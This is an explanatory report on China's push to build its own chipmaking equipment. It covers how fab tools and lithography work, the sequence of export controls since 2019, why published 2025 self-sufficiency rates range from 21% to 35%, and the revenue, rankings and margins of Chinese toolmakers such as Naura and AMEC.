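# China's domestic chipmaking equipment: what self-sufficiency figures show, and how far it can offset export controls

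## How chips are made, and which machines China may not buy

Chipmaking equipment is the machinery that turns blank discs of silicon into chips. American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of it, and since 2019 their governments have restricted what those companies may sell to China. China is trying to replace foreign machines with its own, an effort that began before the restrictions. A Chinese government roadmap of September 2015 set targets and deadlines for the domestic share of the equipment market, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

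### One wafer's way through the factory

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The wafer goes through a similar sequence of machines for nearly every layer.

First, a deposition machine coats the wafer with a very thin film of metal or insulating material. In atomic layer deposition, the most demanding kind, the film grows one layer of atoms at a time. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, lead the field. US companies took 61% of worldwide deposition sales in 2024, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET bases its market shares on the revenue companies report, so they are a poor guide to how good any one machine is.

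Lithography, the printing of the circuit pattern, comes next. A coating machine, usually from Tokyo Electron of Japan, spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over the film. A scanner then shines light through a patterned plate called a mask and projects a shrunken image onto the wafer, one small field at a time. The Dutch company ASML dominates the lithography market. Dutch firms have 79% of sales, and Japanese firms, including Nikon and Canon, have 17%.

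After a developer has washed away part of the resist, an etching machine removes the film that was under it. Advanced fabs mostly etch with plasma, an electrically charged gas. American firms, led by Lam Research, hold 59% of this "dry etch" market, and Japanese firms hold 29%. On the layers that contain the transistors, the circuit's tiny switches, an ion implanter shoots charged atoms of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The main suppliers of implanters are two American companies, Applied Materials and Axcelis. Cleaning machines strip the leftover resist and rinse off stray particles. Many of them come from the Japanese firms Screen and Tokyo Electron.

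The wafer's surface is by now uneven, which would blur the next exposure, so a polishing machine grinds it flat with a chemical slurry. CSET says this step recurs dozens of times on each wafer. Applied Materials leads this market too, and US firms have 60% of sales. Inspection machines, chiefly those of the American company KLA, measure the lines, check that each layer is aligned with the one below and look for defects. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps and roughly three months to make.

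American companies are strong at almost every stage of this cycle, but none makes lithography scanners for advanced chips. The United States therefore needs the Dutch and Japanese governments' cooperation to cut China off from lithography machines, which explains much of the history of the export controls.

### Nodes, light and yield

The industry names each manufacturing generation, or node, with a figure in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The figure once measured a part of the transistor, but today it is a label, and a smaller number means only that the fab packs its transistors more densely.

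Density depends heavily on the scanner. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k sums up everything else in the process. Engineers can't push k below 0.25, which leaves the other two terms. The better deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nm. In a dry DUV machine that light crosses air on its way to the wafer, and the best of them print lines of about 57 nm. An immersion DUV machine holds a film of purified water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture and brings the line down to about 38 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners change the light itself, to 13.5 nm, and print lines of about 13 nm. Only ASML sells them.

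A single immersion exposure can print lines about 76 nm apart, centre to centre, but the closest wires in a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart. A fab without EUV can reach that spacing by multipatterning, which builds one dense layer through several rounds of processing. The simplest method is to split the pattern between two masks, print and etch the first half, then print and etch the second half into the gaps. Another is to print widely spaced lines, deposit a film on their sides and remove the original lines, leaving two thin lines in place of each one. Immersion machines can therefore make 7 nm chips, but each critical layer needs extra deposition and etching, and often extra exposures.

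Each added step is another chance for error. In *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), the economist Samirul Ariff Othman says the risks are misalignment and defects, which lower yield. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model it equals e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At one fatal defect per 10 cm², a phone-sized chip of 1 cm² yields about 90% and a large AI processor of 8 cm² about 45%. Doubling the defect rate lowers those yields to about 82% and 20%. Manufacturers reduce the loss by switching off faulty sections and selling the rest of the chip, but a poor process still affects large chips most.

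AI processors are big because their work, multiplying huge tables of numbers, can be spread over as many circuits as the designer can fit. A standard scanner cannot expose a field larger than 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm², and the leading designs have been close to that limit for years. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 had 21 billion transistors on 815 mm² at a 12 nm node. The A100 of 2020 had 54 billion on 826 mm² at 7 nm, and the H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on 814 mm² at a 5 nm-class node. The area hardly changed, so nearly all the growth came from density. Smaller transistors also use less electricity for each calculation, which matters greatly when a data centre runs tens of thousands of processors. An older node can do the same arithmetic, but it takes more chips, more power and more wiring between them. Large AI processors therefore need an advanced node for economic reasons, and the dispute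 over the controls is partly about how much the older route costs.

### The controls, in order

The first important refusal came from the Netherlands, and in effect it barred China from buying EUV scanners. In 2018 the Dutch government had licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, according to press accounts SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American officials looked for a way to block the sale but found none, because US rules covered a foreign-made machine of this kind only if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and ASML's fell short. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how they lobbied the Dutch government instead. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and Rutte received an intelligence report at the White House in July. ASML's licence had expired unused on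 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it, and the $150 million machine was not shipped. Fortune (2024) attributes the block to US rules of 2019, but on Reuters' evidence it was a Dutch licensing decision taken under American pressure.

On 18 December 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to the chipmaker SMIC by adding it to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may send goods under US jurisdiction without a licence. The terms were mild for that list. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*, notes that the department would presume to refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below, and would judge all other applications case by case. Few machines meet that test, since most of the tools that make 7 nm chips also make 28 nm chips. According to Export Compliance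 Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020), a Commerce official conceded that SMIC mostly made older chips and called the listing a "forward-looking technology redline".

The rules of 7 October 2022 went much further. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted certain machines for all of China, and other equipment according to its use. Even an ordinary American pump or valve now needed a licence if the exporter knew it would go to a Chinese fab making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or memory chips beyond set thresholds. BIS also barred "US persons", meaning citizens, residents and companies, from supporting such fabs without a licence. Toolmakers sell know-how along with machines, and CSIS reports that until then their engineers could help an advanced Chinese fab with planning, installation, repairs and troubleshooting, and sometimes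 did contract research on its manufacturing process.

American firms had lost business that Dutch and Japanese competitors could pick up, so the US government pressed both countries to impose similar controls. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did so in September 2023 for ASML's newer immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and later models, though ASML could keep delivering them under existing licences until the end of that year. Neither country's rule names China, but both require licences for a wide range of destinations and let officials decide which applications to refuse.

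BIS has revised its rules repeatedly. In October 2023 it added more types of machine and extended the licence requirement to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The same revision covered two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, when the buyer was an advanced fab. The Dutch took over the licensing of both in September 2024. In its December 2024 *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, BIS claimed jurisdiction over machines made abroad with American technology, but exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. The package also added 140 entries to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers, according to GovConExec's *New US Commerce Rules Target Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export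 to China*. CSIS notes that the October 2022 rules had already cut China's toolmakers off from critical American components and expert help.

There have been fewer new restrictions since then. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" within weeks as part of trade talks with Beijing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027, so an unlisted subsidiary of a listed chipmaker is still not automatically restricted. At the end of 2025 BIS also withdrew the licence-free status of three fabs in China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Enforcement has been tougher. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about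 $252 million, twice the value of the sales in question, for sending machines without a licence to a customer on the Entity List. It had moved assembly and testing to South Korea and wrongly concluded that the machines no longer counted as American.

### What a Chinese fab can buy at the end of 2026

Which machines a Chinese fab can buy depends on what it makes and who owns it. A fab that makes 28 nm chips and whose owner is not on any export-control list still cannot buy an EUV scanner or one of ASML's newer immersion models, because those restrictions cover every buyer in China. It can buy dry scanners, and older immersion scanners if the Dutch government grants a licence. It can also buy most American etching, deposition and inspection machines, except the high-performance types that BIS controls for the whole country.

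A fab making 7 nm chips faces far tighter controls. Without a licence from BIS, it cannot get even ordinary American machines and parts, or help from American technicians. Dutch and Japanese firms may still be able to sell it equipment that is on neither government's list, because allied rules do not fully match the American ones. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to close that gap. When Stan (2026) reported on the act in December, in *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act*, Congress had put it into its draft defence bill but had not yet voted on it.

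A countrywide ban on a type of machine is fairly easy to police, because no such machine should be in China. If a ban covers only certain uses, the seller has to know how the buyer uses the machine, which is hard when one company runs old and new production lines side by side and most machines work on both.

Controls on finished AI chips limit how much foreign computing power China can use, while controls on machines limit how much it can make at home, and the two can move in opposite directions. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar processors case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026), but the machine controls stayed in place. BIS tightened access to computing power again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence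 for advanced chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent out large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### What it means to offset a control

China has fully offset an export control when domestic machines let it make the chips it would otherwise have made with foreign ones, in the same quantity, of the same quality and at the same cost. A fab that makes a few thousand 7 nm wafers at poor yield shows that production is possible, but it offsets only part of the loss.

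On this definition, many purchases of Chinese equipment do not offset export controls at all. If a 28 nm fab chooses a Chinese etching machine over an American one it was free to buy, the localisation rate (the Chinese share of equipment purchases) rises, but the controls are just as effective as before. Imported AI chips do not count as an offset either, nor do 7 nm chips made with foreign scanners bought before the rules changed. Both give China computing power, but no Chinese machine has replaced a forbidden one. The offset can also be partial. A Chinese scanner might print lines as narrow as an ASML scanner's but expose half as many wafers an hour, so the fab would need two, plus the floor space and staff to run both.

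## How a self-sufficiency rate is calculated, and why the 2025 figures disagree

Brokers, market researchers and a Chinese industry association publish localisation rates, sometimes calling them self-sufficiency rates. Most of their figures for 2025 lie between 21% and 35%. The sources count different things, which probably explains most of the gap, though press reports tend to treat the figures as rival estimates of one quantity.

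In its usual form the rate is a fraction:

localisation rate = Chinese suppliers' sales to fabs in China ÷ all equipment those fabs buy

The brokerage Bernstein publishes enough detail for readers to reproduce its calculation. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026) covers wafer fab equipment, the machines that process wafers, and excludes most packaging and testing equipment. Bernstein adds $39.2 billion of imports in 2025, taken from Chinese customs records, to Chinese toolmakers' domestic sales, which it rounds to $11 billion. Its tables put the whole market at $49.7 billion, so the unrounded figure for domestic sales must be about $10.5 billion. Dividing that by the whole market gives a self-sufficiency rate of 21%. Bernstein's rates for 2024 and 2017 are 16% and 4%.

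Imports affect this fraction as much as Chinese sales do. Bernstein's *中国半导体资本设备* forecast that foreign suppliers' revenue in China would fall by 23% in 2025. An older version of Lin and colleagues' chart, which includes the same fall, puts foreign firms' equipment sales at $29 billion and Chinese firms' at about $10 billion, for a rate of 26%. Chinese firms did sell about $10 billion, but imports rose by 3%, so the rate came out five points lower than Bernstein had expected. In 2026, lower imports could raise the rate. Imports in the first four months were 13% lower than a year earlier, mainly because fabs imported less lithography and inspection equipment. If they stayed that low all year, the rate would rise above 23% even with no growth in Chinese sales, though Bernstein expects imports to recover.

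Timing also distorts the rate somewhat, because Chinese toolmakers usually record revenue about a year after an order, while foreign ones do so within one or two quarters, once the machine has shipped. The 2025 rate therefore compares Chinese machines ordered mostly in 2024 with foreign machines ordered mostly in 2025. When orders for Chinese machines are growing fast, the rate lags behind the Chinese share of new orders. Lin and colleagues also warn that stockpiling may inflate the import figures. Foreign machines in storage lower the localisation rate as much as those in use.

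### What goes into the count

A self-sufficiency rate can measure the domestic share of equipment by value or by number of machines. An advanced scanner counts for far more than a cleaning machine by value, but the same by number. China's rate is lower by value because Chinese machines cost less on average. According to Lin and colleagues, Chinese toolmakers can undercut foreign ones by about 20% on some newly developed machines for older logic chips. They also sell few of the most expensive types.

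Suppose a fab has 100 machines, 35 of them Chinese, and a Chinese machine costs on average 55% as much as a foreign one (an assumption, not a measured price). If a foreign machine costs $10 million, the 35 Chinese machines cost $192.5 million and the 65 foreign ones $650 million. The Chinese share is then 35% by number but only about 23% by value. A 20% discount on otherwise similar machines would lower the share only to 30%, so a gap this wide also requires Chinese and foreign suppliers to sell different types of machine.

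A rate can also cover either one year's purchases (the flow share) or every machine in the fabs (the stock share). Fabs keep machines for many years, so when the flow share rises, the stock share follows slowly. *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the market-research firm Yole Group, puts the localisation rate, a flow share, at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025. If the rate rose evenly between those years and fabs spent the same amount each year, the yearly shares would average 15.6%, and Chinese machines would make up that share of everything the fabs bought over the five years. Spending actually grew, which gives the later years more weight, but assuming steady growth between Yole's market totals for 2021 and 2025 raises the result only to about 16%.

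Bernstein's estimates imply that fabs in China spent about $230 billion on wafer fab equipment from 2017 to 2025 and that Chinese toolmakers received about 13% of it. The flow share, which covers current purchases, is the better guide to who equips new production lines. The stock share, which covers equipment bought over many years, would matter more if foreign companies stopped supplying parts and servicing, because it indicates how many existing machines would lose that support.

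Some sources include packaging and test equipment, which is used after wafer processing, and this tends to raise the rate. 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cites figures that the research firm MIR gave the Nikkei newspaper. By purchase value, Chinese firms supplied 21% of wafer fab equipment in 2025, up from 10% in 2021. Their share of packaging and test equipment rose from 19% to 36% over the same period. If packaging and test made up a tenth of all spending, the combined rate for 2025 would be 22.5%.

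Foreign chipmakers also run fabs in China, and analysts have to decide whether to count their purchases in the denominator. Bernstein does, putting them at $2.1 billion, or 4% of spending, in 2025. Leaving them out would raise its rate by at most one percentage point, so this choice explains little of the disagreement between the 2025 figures.

Toolmakers' accounts can also distort the rate. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, has battery and solar businesses that bring in about 18% of its revenue, according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS. Its public accounts do not report them separately, so using its total revenue overstates its sales to fabs. Bernstein adjusts each toolmaker's revenue for the shares that come from chip equipment and from China. Without these adjustments, Bernstein's rate of 21% would be about 25% if every Chinese toolmaker had Naura's mix of business.

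Unlisted suppliers create an error in the other direction, because leaving out their sales makes the rate too low. Bernstein works mainly from the accounts of ten or so listed Chinese toolmakers and uses its own estimates for private companies. CSIS warns that its own data omit the equipment that Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design company, makes for its network of chip factories. Every $1 billion of Chinese sales that Bernstein missed would add about 1.5 percentage points to its rate. The effect could be largest in advanced manufacturing, where Huawei has the most reason to develop machines privately.

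### The figures side by side

Apart from Bernstein, Yole and MIR, three organisations have published rates for 2025 that news reports often cite. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's figure appeared in English in TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Deloitte China published its figure in a white paper on the chip industry, according to Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026). The Chinese analysis firm Jiwei gives two rates, based on different definitions. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, explains them.

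| Source | Localisation rate | What it measures | Gaps and unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, from Lin and colleagues | 16% in 2024, 21% in 2025 | One year's purchases by value, wafer fab equipment only | Private suppliers' sales are Bernstein's estimates |
| Yole Group | 8% in 2021, 23.2% in 2025, 39% projected for 2030 | One year's market, including test equipment and wafer bonders | Full method not public |
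| MIR, from 芯智讯 | 10% in 2021, 21% in 2025 | One year's purchases by value, wafer fab equipment only | Which suppliers and fabs it covers |
| Jiwei, from 이 | 23% by sales and 35% by installation in 2025 | Chinese companies' yearly spending; machines in fabs | Scope of equipment; whether "installed" means all machines or new ones |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association, from TrendForce | 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 | Equipment "used" in China | Value or number, flow or stock, scope |
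| Deloitte China, from Financial News | 35% in 2025 | Share of a $55.9 billion Chinese market | Origin of the rate |
| CSIS | 9.6% in 2023 | One year's purchases by value, by customers operating in China | Misses Huawei's own equipment |

Bernstein and Yole seem to agree on how much Chinese toolmakers sold in 2025 and to disagree mainly about foreign toolmakers' sales. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* puts the whole market at $46.7 billion that year. If Yole's rate is a share of that total, Chinese toolmakers sold about $10.8 billion of equipment, within 3% of Bernstein's $10.5 billion. Yole has the smaller total even though it counts more kinds of equipment, and its public summaries do not explain why.

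The market total that other sources use most often comes from SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association. It reports that sales in China fell 0.5% in 2025 to $49.3 billion, out of $135.1 billion worldwide. Both totals include test, assembly and packaging equipment. SEMI compiles them from reports by its own members and those of a Japanese association, so they may omit Chinese toolmakers outside these groups. That could be one reason why Bernstein's total is slightly higher, even though it covers only wafer fab equipment. The choice of market total cannot explain the gap between self-sufficiency figures of 21% and 35%. Dividing Bernstein's $10.5 billion for Chinese toolmakers' sales by each total gives 22.5% with Yole's, 21% with SEMI's and 19% with the $55.9 billion that Deloitte uses.

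Two other Chinese estimates are also well below 35%. 周 and 李 (2026), of the brokerage Dongwu Securities, expected a rate of 22% for 2025, up from 20% in 2024. Their figure for 2017, however, is 13%, three times Bernstein's. The two brokerages therefore nearly agree on the 2025 rate, but Dongwu's figures show a gain of nine percentage points since 2017 and Bernstein's a gain of seventeen. According to TMTPost's *Huawei's Kirin 9020 Return Signals New Era for China's Semiconductor Industry*, the chairman of AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching machines, said in September 2025 that the rate had risen from 14% in 2024 to 18%. He expected the Chinese market to reach $38.1 billion that year, which is less than Bernstein's figure for imports alone.

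The forecasts differ more than the estimates. Yole expects 39% in 2030, whereas Lin and colleagues expect 26% in 2026, 34% in 2027 and 43% in 2028. Lin and colleagues assume that imports will stay at about $44 billion in 2027 and 2028 while Chinese sales grow by roughly half each year, reaching $33 billion in 2028. If Chinese sales grew by only a quarter a year from the $15 billion that Bernstein expects for 2026, the rate in 2028 would be about 35%. Earlier forecasts give reason for caution, because they were far higher than every estimate for 2025 in the table. The research firm LeadLeo, in a report by 张 (2024), expected 50% in 2025, and TrendForce's *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Industry Booming, Self-Sufficiency to Reach 50% by 2025* (2025) described reports with the same forecast as late as February 2025.

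### Where the 35% comes from

The industry association released its 35% figure in January 2026. TrendForce reported it on 12 January, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, which cited the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, which cited the association. TrendForce described the figure as the share of domestic equipment "used" in China. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026), published two days later in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, described it the same way. Neither article defines "used" or specifies whether the association counted machines or money.

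In June, 芯智讯 attributed to the association a rate of about 35% for "mainstream" equipment in early 2026, which is a different period and perhaps a narrower class of machine. In September, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES published the same two figures, 25% for 2024 and 35% for 2025. In that article, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, Wang (2026) described them as shares of the tools "installed" at fabs in China.

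Jiwei's figures, which ETNews had published a day earlier, are the best clue to what the 35% means. Jiwei's rate "by sales", the Chinese-made share of what Chinese companies spent on new equipment during the year, was 23%. Its rate "by installation", which covers equipment already in the fabs, rose from 25% to 35%. ETNews takes this to mean that one machine in three is Chinese. Jiwei's installation figures match the association's for both years, so they probably belong to the same series.

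The 35% figure is hard to believe if it measures share by value. It would mean Chinese sales of about $17 billion on SEMI's market total, or nearly $20 billion on Deloitte's, while Bernstein and Yole estimate $10.5 billion to $11 billion. Unlisted suppliers would have to sell several billion dollars' worth of equipment that both firms missed. TrendForce's report also gives the domestic share of lithography as 18%, while Yole puts it below 5%, and such a large difference also suggests that the two count differently.

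The rise from 25% to 35% is also hard to explain as a share of all the machines in China's fabs. Bernstein estimates that fabs spent about $180 billion on equipment between 2017 and 2024 and another $50 billion in 2025, so the year's purchases added a little over a quarter to the stock. If the number of machines grew at the same rate, about 70% of those added in 2025 would have to be Chinese to raise the Chinese share of the whole stock from 25% to 35%. The average Chinese machine would then have to cost about an eighth as much as the average foreign one for Chinese machines to make up only 23% of the year's spending. The required Chinese share of new machines would be lower if fabs had scrapped many foreign machines, and higher if the count included machines from before 2017.

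The 35% is most plausibly a share of the number of machines that fabs installed during 2025, regardless of price. At the 55% price ratio from the illustration above, Bernstein's 16% and 21% by value become 26% and 33% by number, close to the association's 25% and 35%. This is an inference from arithmetic, and only the association can settle it. If it is right, the high and low figures for 2025 do not conflict, and the difference between them is not evidence that either side is exaggerating.

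Other sources gave a rate of 35% before the association did. LeadLeo wrote in 2024 that the rate had "already" reached 35%. In October of that year, a Chinese broker's note on Naura, *平台型半导体设备企业，充分把握国产替代机遇* (2024), gave 35% as the rate for 2023. Neither figure can belong to the association's series, which puts 2024 at only 25%. Deloitte's 35%, however, may repeat the association's figure.

### The dispute over 2023

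Analysts had already disagreed about 2023. CSIS found that Chinese firms supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought that year by customers operating in China, and noted that Bernstein put the share at 15%. The difference is about $2 billion in sales by Chinese firms, based on Bernstein's 2023 market total of $36.8 billion. CSIS did not try to reconcile the two figures. Equipment missing from CSIS's data may explain part of the gap, as may Bernstein's estimates for private companies. Bernstein's current chart shows a revised 2023 share of 14%, which narrows the gap only slightly.

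Including the broker's 35%, published rates for 2023 run from under 10% to 35%. Growth rates therefore mean little unless both figures come from the same source. Bernstein's series, which uses one method throughout, shows self-sufficiency rising by half, from 14% to 21%. Comparing CSIS's 9.6% for 2023 with the association's 35% for 2025 would instead suggest that it had more than tripled in two years.

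### Shares of the world market

CSIS gives another figure for 2023 that is easy to confuse with the localisation rate. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of equipment sales worldwide, a third of their share in China. The denominator of a global market share is what all the world's fabs buy, including those in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where Chinese firms sell very little. Ignoring exports,

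global market share ≈ localisation rate × China's share of world equipment purchases

China bought about a third of the world's equipment in 2023, so a 9.6% share of those purchases equals about 3.2% of the world market. For 2025, Bernstein puts China's share of world wafer fab equipment purchases at 41%. Multiplying that by a localisation rate of 21% gives Chinese toolmakers between 8% and 9% of the world market.

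CSET's figures are global shares. For deposition tools, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) gives Chinese firms 9.8% of world sales in 2025, whereas Bernstein gives them 27% of purchases in China. Both numbers can be right because they measure different markets, but confusing them would change the apparent strength of Chinese toolmakers almost threefold.

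The two measures can move in opposite directions. Dohmen and Feldgoise found that Chinese firms lost global market share in 2025 in all the major categories of assembly, test and packaging equipment. MIR's figures show that Chinese firms nearly doubled their share of such equipment at home between 2021 and 2025. The periods differ, but even within a single year, Chinese firms could gain share at home and lose it globally if sales grew fast enough elsewhere. SEMI reports that world sales of test equipment jumped by 55% in 2025, largely because AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor, need more testing. Much of that demand was outside China, where Chinese toolmakers have few customers.

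The same effect may soon hold down China's share of wafer fab equipment. Lin and colleagues expect purchases to grow in 2026 by 25% outside China and by about 15% in China. SEMI has since reported that worldwide equipment sales in the second quarter of 2026 were 23% higher than a year earlier. The global share is the right measure of whether Chinese toolmakers threaten foreign ones in other countries, but a poor measure of how much Chinese fabs depend on foreign machines, because a boom in Taiwan can lower it while nothing changes in China.

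### From purchases to production

When the localisation rate rises, Chinese toolmakers have gained a larger share of fabs' spending, but foreign firms' sales can grow too. In 2025, according to Bernstein's figures, Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by about $3 billion and imports by about $1.3 billion. Foreign firms had their best year in China so far.

The localisation rate also treats all foreign suppliers alike, so it does not change when a fab replaces an American machine with a Japanese one, even though the fab becomes less exposed to American controls. In a companion note, Lin and colleagues report that Tokyo Electron's revenue in China grew by 25% a year from 2018 to 2024, compared with 12% for Applied Materials and 15% for Lam Research. They attribute this to Chinese fabs, whose first priority was to replace American machines with either Chinese or other foreign ones. The pattern reversed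 in 2025, when Lam's revenue in China rose by 36% and Tokyo Electron's fell by 20%, probably because most of the new demand came from advanced logic fabs, which use many of Lam's etching machines.

A single rate also doesn't show which chips the Chinese machines make. Bernstein divides spending in 2025 into $20.6 billion for older logic chips, $19.2 billion for advanced logic and $7.7 billion for memory, with the rest going to foreign-owned fabs. The overall rate could be 21% whether Chinese firms supplied mostly the older fabs or mostly the advanced ones. The sources disagree about this. CSIS wrote that the equipment Chinese firms sold was almost exclusively for older nodes. According to Lin and colleagues, the increase in localisation before 2025 came mainly from advanced logic and from NAND, the flash memory in phones and storage drives, because those fabs were under the most pressure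 to replace foreign machines. This matters because Chinese machines in older fabs do little to offset the export controls.

The calculation also leaves out performance. According to Lin and colleagues, Chinese machines still trail the leading foreign ones in yield and in uptime, the share of time a machine is ready to run, although the gap is closing quickly for some types. An unreliable machine adds as much to the localisation rate as a reliable one of the same price, and if breakdowns force the fab to buy a spare, the rate rises further. A Chinese machine also counts as wholly Chinese even if its maker imports important components.

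The rate is only loosely related to a country's ability to make chips, as South Korea shows. ETNews puts the domestic share of installed equipment there at around 20%, well below China's 35% by installation. Yet Korean companies lead the world in memory chips because they can buy the foreign machines they need. Their low rate would become a serious weakness only if that supply stopped.

Some foreign equipment supply to China has already stopped. If the rest stopped too, existing fabs might keep up most of their output for a time, since the foreign machines they own would still run. A new fab might produce nothing if even one necessary type of machine had no Chinese version. A self-sufficiency rate of 21% therefore does not mean that fabs could go on making 21% of their chips.

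## How Chinese toolmakers have grown, by type of machine

Revenue at Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, grew about 45% a year, from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 39.35 billion in 2025. The 2020 figure comes from KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia analysis, and the 2025 figure from a broker's note, *北方华创 (002371)* (2026). KrASIA also reports that over the same five years revenue more than quintupled at AMEC, known mainly for etching machines, and grew thirteenfold at Piotech, a deposition specialist. AMEC's revenue rose 37% in 2025 to 12.4 billion yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. Revenue at ACM Research, which makes cleaning machines and operates mainly in Shanghai, grew more slowly, by 15% to $901 million.

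Naura's total includes electronic components, which brought in 2.58 billion yuan in 2025. Its chip equipment sales rose by more than 50% that year, according to another broker's note, *营收端持续高增长，新品影响短期毛利率* (2026), so they grew faster than the company's total sales.

Growth slowed in 2026. The figures below come from the companies' reports for the first nine months, as published by the Securities Times (*订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜*, 2026), 陈 (*前三季度营收首次破百亿，中微公司归母净利大增241%*, 2026), 金融界 (*盛美上海第三季度归母净利润同比降85.70%*, 2026) and 中财网 (*华海清科CMP批量放量 高端装备平台化加速兑现*, 2026).

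| Company | Main machines | Revenue, January to September 2026 (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in the third quarter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | Etching, deposition and most others | 31.5 | 15% | 1% |
| AMEC | Etching, deposition | 10.3 | 28% | 17% |
| Changchuan | Chip testing | 5.9 | 57% | 54% |
| ACM Research (Shanghai unit) | Cleaning | 5.7 | 12% | 8% |
| Piotech | Deposition | 5.2 | 24% | 2% |
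| Hwatsing | Polishing | 4.2 | 31% | – |

The slowdown came despite strong demand. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports record orders but warns that late component deliveries could delay revenue. Naura told investors that shortages of certain supplies were holding up some deliveries. ACM Research's Shanghai unit had a 17.1 billion yuan order backlog at the end of September, 88% more than a year earlier and enough for about 27 months at its current rate of sales.

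### Rank, profit and consolidation

Rankings disagree about how large these companies are by world standards. *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* (Ma, 2026) cites the Japanese research firm Global Net, which ranked Naura fifth in the world in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, with AMEC 13th and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a lithography company, 20th. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* has the same top four but gives fifth place to KLA, the American inspection company. TechInsights is almost certainly right about fifth place, because Tom's Hardware's figures imply total KLA sales of about $12 billion in fiscal 2025, while Naura's revenue was about $5.8 billion at the exchange rate KrASIA uses. Global Net worked partly from estimates, and the brokers' forecasts for Naura that Ma quotes were 19% to 32% too high.

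SMEE's ranking is also doubtful. It ranks above ACM Research, which suggests sales of at least $900 million, but CSET puts the combined share of all Chinese firms at 0.2% of world lithography sales, which would be less than $100 million. SMEE also sells packaging machines, which CSET counts separately, but for the ranking to be right, they would have to bring in roughly ten times as much as its scanners for fabs.

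Some of the toolmakers' growth has come from accepting lower margins. Naura's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 42.9% in 2024 to 40.1% in 2025 and stood at 39.4% in the first nine months of 2026. The company blamed bulk discounts and the cost of upgrading parts on new machines that customers were still testing. Hwatsing's margin fell by two points, which 中财网 describes as a deliberate concession to win market share. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, told Nikkei that Chinese suppliers may be undercutting each other in a "race to the bottom". The secretary-general of an industry association counts about ten developers of lithography machines and often more than ten, or even twenty, for other types, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026).

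Piotech's margin rose by more than eight percentage points in the first nine months of 2026 as its newer machines entered volume production. A year earlier, its profit had been falling because it was bearing the cost of machines still in customer trials. The industry's low margins are therefore probably due partly to the temporary cost of introducing new products, although price competition may last longer.

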